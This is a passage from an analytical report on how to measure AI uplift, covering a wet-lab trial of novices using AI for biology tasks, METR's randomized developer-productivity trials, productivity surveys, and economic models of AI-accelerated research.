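| RNA quantification | 5 of 7 (71%) | 8 of 14 (57%) |

The cell culture milestone works well as a proxy. In cloning, if people who reached the milestone had passed at the same rate with AI as without it, about 17 of the 22 who reached it in the AI arm would have passed, but only 12 did. The numbers are small enough for chance to explain the gap. AI may also have helped weaker participants reach the milestone, who then got stuck, or participants may have run out of time. Giving everyone who reached the milestone a few more weeks would help separate these explanations.

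Earlier steps are even less reliable. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined one step of the cloning task using participants' notebooks and chat records. In the original analysis, 56 people in the AI arm had requested the correct materials and 12 of them went on to pass, so it looked as if most had failed because they lacked hand skills. But many had requested several options, only some of them correct, and then used the wrong ones. In their last attempts, 27 people used the wrong materials and another four chose the wrong method. That left 29 who could have succeeded, so the success rate at the hands-on stage could have been as high as 41 percent, rather than the 21 percent implied by the original coding.

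The step gave people credit for requesting the right material even if they also requested several wrong ones, which is easy to do with a chatbot that suggests a long list. Hong and colleagues had already found that the AI arm submitted its first requests for materials sooner than the internet arm but requested the correct ones at about the same rate. The recount covered only the AI arm, so it can't show whether the generous scoring favored AI, since the internet arm may have benefited too.

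On this evidence, a late milestone can stand in for finishing if people who reach it go on to pass at similar rates in both arms. Early steps, such as a trainee at the housing office opening the file, are poor evidence that more people will finish. They can still show where people get stuck, and a change in them may be the first sign that a new model is more useful.

### What the researchers planned and what they added

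Pre-registration means publicly recording the outcomes to be measured and the planned analysis before seeing the results, so that researchers can't choose whichever measure turns out best. This matters a great deal in a trial with one composite, five tasks, four milestones and 22 steps, because at least one of these measures would probably favor AI by chance even if AI had no effect.

Before participants began, Hong and colleagues registered the trial, with the core sequence as the main outcome and milestones as partial outcomes. After the trial had started, but before they learned who was in which arm, they registered a detailed analysis plan. It covered pass rates for single tasks, a separate analysis of people who attended fully, and the time people took to succeed. The pooled estimate of 1.42 came afterwards, and the researchers describe the step-by-step findings as exploratory. Those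 findings can help the next team decide what to register, but they can't overturn the null result on the main outcome.

The team also changed some rules. On the second day, it added an easier micropipetting milestone because so few people were passing the warm-up that gave access to the other tasks. It replaced its planned statistical test with one suited to small numbers of successes, and it lowered the virus production pass mark after the work had ended. The researchers did not yet know the arms' results, so they could not have made these changes to favor one of them. But the lower pass mark changed what counted as success, so a reader comparing this trial with a repeat would need to check that both used the same pass mark.

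### Why the gain was smaller than in written tests

Written tests had suggested a much larger effect. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that leading virologists averaged 22 percent on parts of the Virology Capabilities Test, novices using AI scored 28 percent, and the latest models alone scored 55 to 61 percent. AI raised novices' odds of a correct answer about fourfold in Zhang and colleagues' study, but it raised the odds of passing cell culture, the core task that people passed most often, about 1.8-fold in the laboratory.

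Low pass rates explain why the main outcome was so uncertain, but they can't explain the modest gain in cell culture, which more than half of each arm passed.

Hong and colleagues suggest that the tests make the models look better than they are because experts write the questions. Experts know which details matter, include them in the question and can spot a bad answer, while novices often can't do any of this. The chat records support this explanation. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the mid-2025 models handled poorly written questions much worse than 2026 models do.

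Tacit knowledge is another possible explanation. Both arms rated YouTube the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because videos show how to do things by hand. But the differences between tasks don't fit this explanation well. Cell culture depends heavily on technique and on judging by eye whether cells are healthy, yet 55 percent of the internet arm passed it without a teacher, and AI seemed to help. AI did not raise the pass rate in cloning, even though part of that task is working with sequences on a computer, which a model ought to be good at.

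The participants may also not have used the models effectively. Forty percent of the AI arm never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model diagnose a failed experiment. Neither heavier use of the models nor more uploaded images was associated with passing cell culture. This is only weak evidence against the explanation, since people who are struggling may ask more questions. A trial could test it by giving one AI arm brief general training and another several days of practice on laboratory problems.

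Wrong answers probably mattered most in cloning. Joe Torres, another of the trial's authors, told reporters that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes in the transcripts. If wrong advice was the main obstacle, a repeat with current models could find a much larger uplift, and the 2025 result is weak evidence about the danger now. Better models would change less if the obstacle was hand skills. The recount suggests that wrong advice was the main obstacle, at least in cloning.

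### What the trial left out

Participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, either of which can stop a real project before it starts. The composite counts people who passed three separate tests, but someone making a virus would have to carry the product of each stage into the next, along with any mistakes. The cloning task was also simpler than real cloning, and Active Site notes that the trial's virus is generally considered easier to make than influenza.

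These omissions probably made the pass rates in both arms higher than novices could achieve alone. Their effect on uplift is harder to predict. AI might help a great deal with planning and finding supplies, in which case the trial missed some of AI's benefit. Or the extra obstacles might stop nearly everyone, with or without AI.

Righetti argues that nobody yet knows whether trials like this one overestimate or underestimate real effects. They might underestimate them because people need time to learn to use a model and other developers need months to build tools around it. He considers the trial informative partly because it surprised most experts and partly because it helped to establish how many novices can do this work without AI, which experts had disagreed about. With that baseline, a future trial that finds, say, a 15-point uplift will be easier to interpret.

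*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, tried to estimate how much a change in the trial's outcome would matter outside the laboratory. It surveyed 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Most thought that success on the trial's tasks was strongly correlated with the ability to make an influenza virus. They then imagined a repeat in which 25 percent of the AI arm and 5 percent of the internet arm passed the core sequence. Their median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 rose from 0.3 to 0.7 percent, so they expected a fivefold uplift on the proxy to roughly double the risk. This estimate is based only on judgment, and the same group's median forecast had been that 27 percent of the AI arm would pass the core sequence, about five times as many as did.

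## Measuring time to complete a task

When only nine of 153 people pass, as on Active Site's main outcome, researchers learn little from the other 144. They learn more from completion times, because everyone who finishes adds a number, and 40 minutes can be told apart from 70. If the housing office recorded only whether each trainee beat the median time, which half of all trainees beat, it would lose much of this information. Assuming the times follow a bell curve, it would need about 57 percent more trainees to detect a small difference than if it compared the times themselves.

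Unlike a score out of 10, a minute also means the same thing for a rent claim as for a bug fix. Time converts easily into money too. If the assistant cuts a claim from 50 minutes to 40 and a caseworker costs $30 an hour, it saves $5 a claim, so 12 claims a month cover a $60 monthly licence.

That calculation assumes that people in both arms do equally good work, finish every task and log their time accurately, and that the tasks resemble the job. Even then, time is "only a measure of one aspect of productivity", as METR's Nate Rush told Davison in *Does AI really make coding faster?*, because people can also save time on work that has little value.

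### What has to hold

Quick but careless work takes time to correct later. Suppose the assistant saves 20 minutes per claim but raises the share of wrong decisions from 10 to 25 percent, and each wrong decision takes two hours to correct. The extra errors add an average of 18 minutes per claim, nearly cancelling the saving. A designer can include correction time in the measure by stopping the clock only when the work passes the same check in both arms.

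Leaving unfinished attempts out of the average can make a helpful tool look harmful. Suppose ten trainees have a 90-minute limit. Without AI, six finish in 50 minutes each and four run out of time. With AI, the same six finish in 45 minutes each, three of the others finish in 85, and one runs out of time. The average time among finishers rises from 50 minutes to 58, although nobody became slower. Counting unfinished attempts as 90 minutes gives averages of 66 without AI and 61.5 with it, which at least correctly shows the AI arm as faster. The office should also report how many people finished in each arm.

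The same problem affects METR's time horizons, which express an AI model's ability as the length of task it can complete with a 50 percent success rate, measured by how long the task takes skilled humans. METR bases the human time for each task on successful attempts only. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for failed attempts as well raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent.

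Measuring task time accurately requires a rule for counting time spent waiting for the assistant, since a caseworker might answer email while it drafts a letter. The average time saving depends on the mix of tasks, because AI speeds up some far more than others. As METR explains in its note on old and new tasks, the mix also determines whether the time saving understates or overstates the gain in value.

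### METR's early-2025 trial

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) tried to meet all these conditions in real work in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. METR recruited 16 developers who had worked on their mature open-source projects for an average of five years. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. Each developer listed real tasks, such as bug fixes and new features, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI.

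METR then used a simulated coin flip to decide whether each task would allow AI or forbid generative AI. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tools they liked, or none. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. They completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without, and the average task took two hours.

Each developer worked in both arms, so a naturally fast developer shortened the times in both. This let METR get a usable estimate from 16 people. The drawback was that every participant had to agree to do about half of the listed work without AI, though few seem to have minded in early 2025.

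In METR's study, developers took 19 percent longer to complete tasks when they were allowed to use AI (95 percent confidence interval 2 to 39 percent), but they believed that AI had made them faster.

### The regression behind the 19 percent

Task times vary enormously, and a few long tasks can dominate an average. Becker and colleagues therefore analyzed the logarithm of each time, which turns proportional changes into equal steps, so that going from 30 minutes to 60 counts the same as going from two hours to four. They fitted this equation to the 246 tasks:

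log *T* = *α* + *β* × *AI* + *δ* × log *F* + *ε*

Here *T* is the time a task took, *AI* is 1 if a coin flip assigned the task to allow AI and 0 if it didn't, and *F* is the developer's forecast of the time without AI. The constant *α* sets the general level, *δ* measures how closely actual times follow the forecasts, and *ε* is what the equation leaves unexplained. The effect of AI is *β*. Raising *e* to the power *β* gives the ratio of time with AI to time without it, and subtracting 1 gives the percentage change. A *β* of about 0.174 gives a ratio of 1.19, or 19 percent longer.

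The forecast serves as a measure of a task's difficulty. A five-hour task is more surprising if the developer expected it to take one hour than if they expected five. Forecasts and actual times had a correlation of about 0.6, so the forecasts account for roughly a third of the variation in times. Adjusting for the forecasts removes that variation, which lets the trial reach the same precision with about a third fewer tasks, if the correlation is similar on the log scale. The developers made their forecasts before the coin flip, so the assignment can't have influenced the forecasts.

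The forecast also corrects for chance differences between the two groups of tasks. A simple comparison of average times gives a 34 percent slowdown, compared with 19 percent from the regression. But the tasks with AI allowed happened to be harder, with an average forecast of 116 minutes against 106. Dividing 1.34 by the ratio of those forecasts gives about 1.22, a 22 percent slowdown, which is much closer to the regression's estimate.

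The equation can't make up for having only 16 developers. The interval widened somewhat when the researchers allowed for chance in which developers they recruited. Even before that, its lower end was a slowdown of only 2 percent, so the evidence for a slowdown was weaker than the evidence against the 24 percent saving that developers had forecast.

### How well the first trial met its conditions

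METR relied on the projects' own standards for quality. Another developer usually reviewed each piece of work and asked for changes, and the recorded time included making them. Corrections took an average of 15 minutes with AI allowed and 9 without, a difference that was not statistically significant. For the 27 tasks still unreviewed at the end of the study, METR filled in the average correction time for the task's arm. Adding an hour for every unreviewed task in one arm and nothing in the other moved the estimated slowdown only to 14 or 23 percent, depending on which arm got the hour.

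Developers promised to complete every task once a coin flip had decided whether they could use AI on it, because otherwise they might have skipped hard tasks they had to do without AI. They still left seven tasks unfinished in the arm without AI and six in the arm with it. Among developers who left none unfinished, the slowdown was 21 percent. Developers also deliberately dropped 24 tasks, most often because the task proved too hard. METR reviewed these and found no connection between dropping a task and which arm it was in.

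METR told developers to log only the time they spent actively working, so two and a half hours of work spread over a week counted as two and a half hours, and days spent waiting for a reviewer did not count. Developers also recorded their screens. On the tasks where METR could compare the two measures, the recordings gave a 25 percent slowdown and the developers' logs gave 24 percent. METR paid developers $150 an hour, so nobody lost money by working carefully. A bonus per task might have tempted developers to rush or to split up tasks.

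The tasks were real, but METR had asked developers to break long ones into pieces of two hours or less, and one developer said the work was "sampled from the small end". The trial also left out reviewing other people's code and discussing designs. Developers slowed down more on the kinds of task they knew best, so the result may not apply to people working on unfamiliar code.

Claims about smaller groups of participants were much more fragile. Only one developer seemed to have more than 50 hours' experience with Cursor, and that person appeared to be about 25 percent faster with AI. After METR published the paper, a second developer reported having had over 100 hours of experience all along. Including this developer's tasks reduced the apparent speedup to about zero.

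### The late-2025 trial

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools and a wider range of developers. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reported the results the following February. Ten developers returned from the first trial and 47 new ones joined. Together they worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories, some smaller and newer than those in the first trial. METR again assigned AI use task by task, but this time it paid developers $50 an hour.

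| Group | Change in time with AI allowed | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

A minus sign means that tasks took less time. Both late-2025 intervals include zero, so neither result alone establishes a speedup.

METR estimated that tasks took 19 percent longer with AI in the first trial, and 18 percent less time for the returning developers in the later one. METR calls the later result "a speedup of -18%", which is easy to misread as a slowdown, and *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, wrongly describes it as "essentially unchanged" from the first trial. If the two estimates were independent, the change would be about 2.3 standard errors, which chance alone would produce roughly one time in forty.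 It's still hard to say how much of the change came from better AI, because the pay, the tasks and the set of developers also changed.

METR concluded that the estimate is "likely a bad proxy" for AI's real effect on these developers' productivity. In its *Progress Report* (2026), METR calls the method "now unreliable" but also judges that recent models speed developers up materially.

### Tasks and people missing from the trial

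The main problem was that developers had come to rely on AI. More of them refused to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without it. Of those who did take part, 30 to 50 percent told METR (2026) that they were leaving some tasks out of the study for the same reason. One developer said they avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

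A trial can underestimate the time AI saves if developers withhold the tasks it helps most. For example, a developer might have ten tasks that would each take an hour by hand. AI makes seven of them 1.1 times as fast and three of them 5 times as fast, so all ten take 6.96 hours, a saving of 30 percent. If the developer withholds the three that AI helps most, the trial measures seven hours of work that takes 6.36 hours with AI, a saving of 9 percent.

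| Fast tasks withheld | Hours by hand | Hours with AI | Measured saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 6.96 | 30% |
| One | 9 | 6.76 | 25% |
| Two | 8 | 6.56 | 18% |
| All three | 7 | 6.36 | 9% |

Neither a larger sample nor random assignment helps, because the withheld tasks never reach the coin flip.

For the full set of ten tasks, METR's regression would report a saving of 42 percent, while total hours fall by 30 percent. The regression measures the average proportional change per task, using a log scale. Cutting a task from 60 minutes to 12 saves about ten times as many minutes as cutting one from 60 to 55, but it counts about 18 times as much on the log scale. Becker and colleagues' conversion from *β* to average time assumes that the unexplained variation is unrelated to whether AI was allowed, and this assumption fails when AI helps some tasks far more than others. An employer who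 pays by the hour needs the 30 percent figure, so a study designer who expects such differences should report the ratio of total hours next to the regression.

Likewise, if the developers who gain most from AI refuse to join, the trial measures the effect on those who gain less. The lower pay probably drove away more of them, though METR thinks developers' rising expectations of AI were the main cause. Nobody can separate the two influences, because METR cut the pay in the same period that the tools improved. A team that plans to repeat a trial should keep the pay the same.

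### Two tasks at once

By late 2025, many developers were using agents and could work on something else while an agent handled a task. Timing methods that assign each minute to a single task don't work then.

A developer has two tasks that would each take 50 minutes by hand. The developer starts an agent on both, switches between them, and finishes both after 60 minutes, 40 percent less than the 100 minutes they would have taken by hand. But the developer logs 60 minutes for each task, since each was in progress for an hour, so the trial's data show the tasks taking 20 percent longer with AI.

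Splitting the shared hour would give 30 minutes per task and the correct saving. If the developer spent only 20 minutes of that hour directing and checking the agents, and the other 40 on unrelated work, logging only the 20 minutes would give a saving in human time of 80 percent. A company needs this figure to work out wage costs, but it needs the full 60 minutes to plan for a deadline.

METR's early-2025 rule about active time worked partly because developers spent only about 4 percent of their time waiting for AI output, according to the trial's screen recordings. When participants use agents, the study designer has to tell them explicitly how to log overlapping work. Adding up each person's logs for a day is an easy check for double counting, which must have happened if someone logged 120 minutes in a 60-minute period.

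Overlap can also contaminate the control arm. A developer may do a task by hand while an agent works on another in the background, and stop occasionally to check on it. These interruptions make the task without AI take longer, so AI looks more helpful than it is, and neither log will show the cause.

### Which way the errors point

METR concludes that its estimate is probably a lower bound on the true speedup. The missing developers and tasks do bias the estimate downward, but some of the trial's other flaws, which METR considered less severe, could bias it upward.

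Some developers were less likely to finish a task when they were randomly assigned to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If people mostly abandon long tasks, the tasks left in the control arm are shorter, and AI looks less useful than it is. Others said that the quality of their work differed between arms, for example in how many tests or how much documentation they wrote. Doing more of this work with AI would make AI look less useful by adding to the measured time, while accepting worse code with AI would make it look more useful. Some had also started choosing kinds of task that suit AI, so the time saved on them may exceed the value gained.

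People may also be getting slower without AI. The LessWrong post *cyborg evals* argues that engineers today would take much longer to do a task unaided than engineers did before language models. It imagines a task that took 8 hours in 2024 and would take 20 now. If AI finishes such a task in 4 hours, the speedup is fivefold compared with today's unaided engineer and twofold compared with the engineer of 2024. These numbers are illustrative, and the post doesn't measure the decline. But a decline would make trials from different years harder to compare, because participants in the "no AI" condition would be slower in the later trials.

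AI probably saved these developers more time in late 2025 than METR measured. The data can't show how much more, since nobody knows how many tasks developers withheld or how long those tasks would have taken.

### An outside look at the differences between tasks

In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the blogger TFD (2026) used METR's published data to examine whether AI helped more with some tasks than others. The estimated time saving was 6 percent across the whole sample, 12 percent on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten by at least an hour, and 5 percent on the rest. The developer who gained most saved an estimated 25 percent.

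TFD also roughly estimates what the result would have been if the trial had included the missing tasks and people. It assumes that half of all tasks are missing and that AI's time saving on them is 7 percentage points larger, the gap between the two groups of tasks. This raises the overall saving from 6 percent to about 9.5, halfway between 6 and 13. The same adjustment gives about 28.5 percent for the developer who gained most. The average of the two is about 19 percent, but TFD reports 20, presumably because it used unrounded numbers.

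TFD presents the 20 percent as a deliberately high scenario, and it should be treated only as that. TFD chose the one-hour threshold after trying others, because larger thresholds produced larger differences. The analysis gives no intervals, and it assumes that the missing share is half. It also covers only the tasks that developers submitted. If the withheld tasks included many like the one that would take 20 hours by hand and two with AI, even 20 percent could be far too low.

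The pattern itself is more believable because the early-2025 trial also showed it. AI did not slow developers down on the tasks where they had forecast the largest savings, and the slowdown grew as the forecast savings shrank. Developers misjudged the overall effect of AI but had some ability to rank their tasks by how much it would help. So the tasks they later withheld were probably the ones AI would have helped most.

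### Three ways to repair the design

METR listed several alternatives in February 2026. Some, such as questionnaires and analysis of coding transcripts, do not include a randomized comparison of times, but three do.

| Design | What it repairs | What it leaves or makes worse |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter, more intensive trial, perhaps with higher pay | Fewer people refuse, and they withhold fewer tasks | Costs more per hour; leaves out long projects |
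| Fixed tasks that the researchers choose | Nobody can withhold a task; results are comparable across years | The tasks may not resemble the participants' normal work |
| Assigning whole developers to AI or no AI | Less reason to withhold particular tasks | More people refuse, and the trial needs more of them |

If paid enough, more people might agree to give up AI for a few days than for months. The first trial involved roughly 490 hours of work, or about $74,000 at $150 an hour, so many research groups could afford to restore that rate. But only small tasks fit into a few days. A shorter trial would also reduce selection without removing it, because developers may still hold back tasks they would hate to do by hand.

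With fixed tasks, everyone does the same work, so participants can't choose which tasks to do. The LessWrong post *we need to get serious about uplift studies* proposes estimating once how long each of 50 tasks takes a person without AI, then paying engineers to do them with each new model. It estimates that this would cost around $10,000 per model at an hour per task. Nobody has to work without AI, but the calculated speedup depends on the accuracy of the original estimates. For example, the post estimates that one program would take 80 hours to write without AI. If it would actually take 40, the calculated speedup would be twice the true one.

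Fixed tasks also take away the experts' familiarity with the code, which made METR's first trial informative. An outsider given the same task would spend much of the time learning how the project works. AI might help a great deal with that, in which case the measured speedup would be larger than the maintainers'.

Assigning each developer to work with or without AI on all of their tasks suits agents best, because researchers can divide each person's total hours by the work completed and need not decide which minutes belong to which task. However, this design reduces statistical precision. If 57 developers do 14 tasks each, and a fifth of the variation in task times comes from differences between developers, the roughly 800 tasks carry only as much information as about 220 independent ones. The loss might be smaller in practice, since METR found in its first trial that differences between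 developers explained little once it had accounted for their forecasts. Refusals are a worse problem, because developers who dislike doing half of their work without AI will dislike doing all of it that way even more, and may drop out as soon as they learn which arm they are in.

The housing office is in a better position than METR. It can hand out claims from a common queue, so trainees can't withhold any, and it can assign the assistant to some trainees and not others as part of the job. New caseworkers who have never used the assistant have no habit to give up. The office would face METR's problem if it gave everyone the assistant and ran the trial a year later.

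### What METR has run since

In early December 2026, METR's front page still featured the early-2025 trial and no later trial of the same kind. METR has instead studied the question in several other ways, including the transcript analysis and the survey of technical workers it published earlier in the year.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on internal evidence from the company. This avoids having to recruit developers who are willing to work without AI, and it covers the people whose productivity matters most for the speed of AI research. But outsiders can't check much of the evidence, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

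A pilot with a fixed task came at the end of November. For METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud randomly assigned participants one of two Claude models, Opus 4.6 or the more capable Fable 5. Everyone had eight hours of active human time to speed up the same fine-tuning script, a program that trains an existing AI model further on new data. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speedup of about 1.8 times.

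This design avoids several of the earlier problems. Nobody has to work without AI, so enthusiasts have less reason to refuse, and nobody can withhold a task. Counting only active human time keeps agents' background work from distorting the measurement. The researchers compare how long each group took to reach the same running time, so the design holds quality equal.

Another limitation is that the ratio of 1.8 measures only the gain from one model to the next. No group worked unaided, so the total gain from AI remains unknown. The ratio also depends on the level of performance that the researchers ask both groups to reach. If they had started from Fable 5's eight-hour result, people with Opus 4.6 might have needed more than the eight hours they had to match it. Finally, METR piloted the method on a single task with a numerical score, but much research work, such as deciding which experiment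 to run, has no score that would show when two people have done it equally well.

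## Using self-reports and output counts as measures of productivity

A timing trial needs people who will do part of their work without AI, and developers increasingly refuse. Those who agree also become more expensive to study as AI improves, because unaided tasks take longer compared with aided ones. So researchers turn to cheaper proxies, such as asking people how much AI helps them or counting what they produce. The housing office could do both in an afternoon by emailing its caseworkers a question and looking up how many claims each has closed.

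Self-reports and output counts both lack a control arm. Someone who says that AI makes them twice as fast has to imagine how fast they would work without it, and this year's output can usually be compared only with that of an earlier year, when much else was different.

### Perceived and measured speed

METR's early-2025 trial is the best test of self-reports, because METR both timed the developers and asked them how much AI had changed their task times. The developers thought AI had cut their times by about 20 percent, but it had lengthened them by 19 percent, a gap of about 40 percentage points. METR knows of no other study that has compared survey answers with field measurements of the same quantity for the same people.

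Correcting other surveys for that gap gives different answers depending on the method. Suppose people say that AI makes them three times as fast, so a task takes a third of the time it used to. Adding 39 percentage points to that third gives 72 percent of the old time, or about 1.4 times as fast. The error can also be treated as a ratio. The 2025 developers thought they were 1.25 times as fast and were actually 0.84 times as fast, so they overstated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. Dividing three by 1.5 gives twice as fast. We can't tell from one trial with 16 developers which correction is right, or whether people with a year's practice on better tools still make the same mistake. The trial does show that experienced people can be wrong even about whether AI speeds them up or slows them down.

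Surveys have generally reported larger gains than experiments. But most of the relevant experiments date from 2024 or earlier and most of the surveys from 2025 or later, when the models were much better, so part of the difference may reflect real improvement.

### METR's survey of 349 technical workers

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, 129 academics and doctoral students, 48 founders and managers, and a few others. The median respondent said AI made them three times as fast.

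The survey also asked about value in three ways. Respondents estimated how many months they would have needed to deliver last month's value without AI, how many copies of themselves, all without AI, the team would have to hire to replace them, and what fraction of the value they could have produced without AI. The median answers put value at 1.4 to 2 times what it would have been without AI. METR had expected these answers to be lower than the answer on speed, because Cadillac tasks inflate speed more than value.

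The median respondent put the value gain at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and forecast 2.5 times for March 2027. The 1.3 figure is doubtful because METR's trial was running in the spring of 2025 and found a slowdown. Both results could be right, since the trial covered different people and measured time rather than value, but a respondent's memory of a year ago is a poor baseline.

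The results also depend on who answered. METR recruited through GitHub, university directories, X and its staff's professional networks, and only about 2 percent of the people it emailed replied. People with strong feelings about AI may have been the most likely to spend time on a long questionnaire.

### What consistency checks can catch

Researchers can check whether self-reports are consistent by asking the same thing in several ways. Someone who says they would have needed two months without AI to produce one month's value should also say that they would have produced about half the value in one month without it. In METR's data, the answers to these two questions differed noticeably. METR had also expected larger numbers from the "copies" question, because splitting one person's work among several people wastes effort, but the answers did not clearly show this.

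METR scored each response for anomalies, such as shares of the working week that added up to at least 150 percent, and removed 10 of the 359 respondents. About two thirds of the responses had at least one anomaly. Most of the main results barely changed when METR made the filter stricter or looser, though the median for speed could shift.

These checks catch careless answers but not an error that runs through all of a person's answers. The developers in the 2025 trial would have passed them, even though they forecast a 24 percent time saving beforehand and reported a 20 percent time saving afterwards, and both figures were wrong by about 40 points.

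METR tried to check some of the answers. It looked at seven people who had claimed gains of at least tenfold on two or more of the value questions. Two had public work that METR could inspect, and METR was confident that both had overstated their gains. It was suspicious of two others' claims and had too little information to judge two more. The last person seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of work, though METR suspected that the gain was in quantity rather than value.

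METR's own staff reported the smallest value gains of any group in the survey. They know about the 2025 gap, so they may have corrected for it and given more accurate answers. METR weakly favors this explanation. They may instead have overcorrected, or their work may suit AI less well. The survey can't separate these explanations, but timing some of the staff on tasks with and without AI could.

METR recommends that AI companies wanting to run such surveys ask about value instead of speed, and preferably survey managers or productivity researchers rather than the people doing the work. Managers have more practice at judging what a team's output is worth, although they may see less of how the work gets done.

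### Asking what people would give up

Surveys can also ask people what they would give up to keep AI. In METR's survey, the median participant said they would give up 29 percent of their salary to keep their AI tools for a month. METR considers this weak evidence, partly because Claude estimated the salaries from each person's employer and location. Some people also offered more than their whole estimated salary. And what an employee would give up is a poor measure of AI's value, because most of the benefit goes to the employer.

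OpenAI's *Research acceleration* asked researchers how much of their team's resources they would trade to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30 percent of compute or, in a separate question, 40 percent of headcount. Under a rule of thumb that Kwa uses, the pace of progress depends on labor to the power 0.55 and compute to the power 0.45, so losing that much headcount would slow a team by about a quarter, and losing that much compute would slow it by about 15 percent. If the agents are just worth those losses, they speed up progress about 1.3 times by the headcount answer and 1.2 times by the compute answer. These effects are much smaller than most answers about speed suggest, but they also rest on researchers' guesses, and few researchers have ever had to make the trade.

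METR suggests making the choice real by taking away respondents' AI tools for a month with a stated probability. This would give them a reason to think harder about the price, but they would also have to agree to risk a month without AI, which is what made the trials difficult.

### Sixteen people and a safety decision

Self-reports have also informed a judgment about catastrophic risk. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of automating research because it could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher. Most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous ability had become too easy for the model. The argument therefore relied mainly on an internal survey of 16 staff, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

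METR objected to the small sample, the wording and the coarse answer options, and noted that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. Even if all 16 people had said no, the result would have been compatible with about 17 percent of similar staff saying yes. A survey about full automation also leaves out a danger that could arrive sooner, that of AI greatly speeding up research while people still do part of the work.

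METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because of evidence other than the survey, such as its own evaluations of the model. It would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on what the original report presented.

### From eight times the code to 2.8 times the research

Counting output avoids asking anyone's opinion. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors each merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. (To merge code is to add it to a project's shared codebase.) That does not make each researcher eight times as productive, because research also involves reading, thinking and designing experiments. Kwa used a standard economic model, the Cobb-Douglas function, to work out what the rise might mean:

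*Y* = *C*^*β* × *N*^(1 − *β*)

Here *Y* is the value of a person's research, *C* is the amount of code they produce and *N* is the amount of everything else. The exponent *β* is the share of working time that went to coding before AI. In this model, the best share of time to spend on coding stays the same when coding gets faster. If AI helps only with coding, *N* therefore doesn't change. When code output rises by a factor *M*, the uplift *U* is the new value divided by the old:

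*U* = (*M* × *C*)^*β* × *N*^(1 − *β*) ÷ (*C*^*β* × *N*^(1 − *β*)) = *M*^*β*

With *M* = 8 and *β* = 0.5, *U* is the square root of 8, or about 2.83. The same model, also with *β* = 0.5, describes METR's engineer, whose day was worth the square root of the number of documents times the number of pull requests.

The estimate depends heavily on *β*. If coding took up a third of researchers' time before AI, the uplift would be 2, and if it took up two thirds, the uplift would be 4. Kwa chose one half because it was roughly the median of the values people considered reasonable when he asked them, so the calculation still relies partly on a survey. If AI also made the rest of the work 1.3 times as fast, the estimate would rise to 3.22.

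### Why substitutability barely matters

Cobb-Douglas assumes that the elasticity of substitution between code and other work, *σ*, is 1. This elasticity measures how easily one can replace the other. When *σ* is low, extra code is nearly useless without more of everything else, and when it is high, code can easily replace other work. Kwa then let *σ* vary while keeping the rise in code at eightfold.

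| *σ* | Speedup in coding that would explain eight times the code | Share of time now spent coding | Research uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114× | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23× | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 8× | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8× | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2× | 95% | 3.07 |

The uplift barely moves because two effects nearly cancel. If code can easily replace other work, extra code is worth more, which raises the estimate. But researchers would also have moved much of their time into coding, so a smaller speedup is enough to explain the eightfold rise, which lowers it. Near *σ* = 1, the change in the estimate is roughly

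change in ln *U* ≈ *β*(1 − *β*) × [(ln *M*)² ÷ 2 − ln *M*] × (*σ* − 1)

The term in square brackets is zero when ln *M* is 2, or *M* is about 7.39, and it is only 0.08 when *M* is 8. The estimate is therefore stable only because Anthropic's figure happens to be close to 7.39. Anthropic's count is still rising, and if code output had risen twentyfold, the same model would give an uplift of about 3.4 at a *σ* of 0.5 and 6.0 at a *σ* of 2.

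The eightfold figure also helps rule out some values of *σ*. If code were useless without a fixed amount of other work, even instant coding could at most double the output of someone who used to spend half their time on it. Anthropic could narrow the range further by measuring how much time its researchers now spend coding.

### Longer code and barely useful code

The calculation treats a line of code as equally useful in both periods, which is doubtful because AI systems may write more lines to do the same thing. In METR's early-2025 trial, the ten developers who completed tasks in both conditions added about 1.83 times as many lines when AI was allowed (95 percent confidence interval 1.22 to 2.57). Dividing the 8-fold increase by 1.83 leaves a real increase of 4.4 times and an uplift of about 2.1. The ends of the interval give uplifts of 2.6 and 1.8. Under the Cobb-Douglas version, uplift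 falls to 2 when AI code is twice as long as it needs to be.

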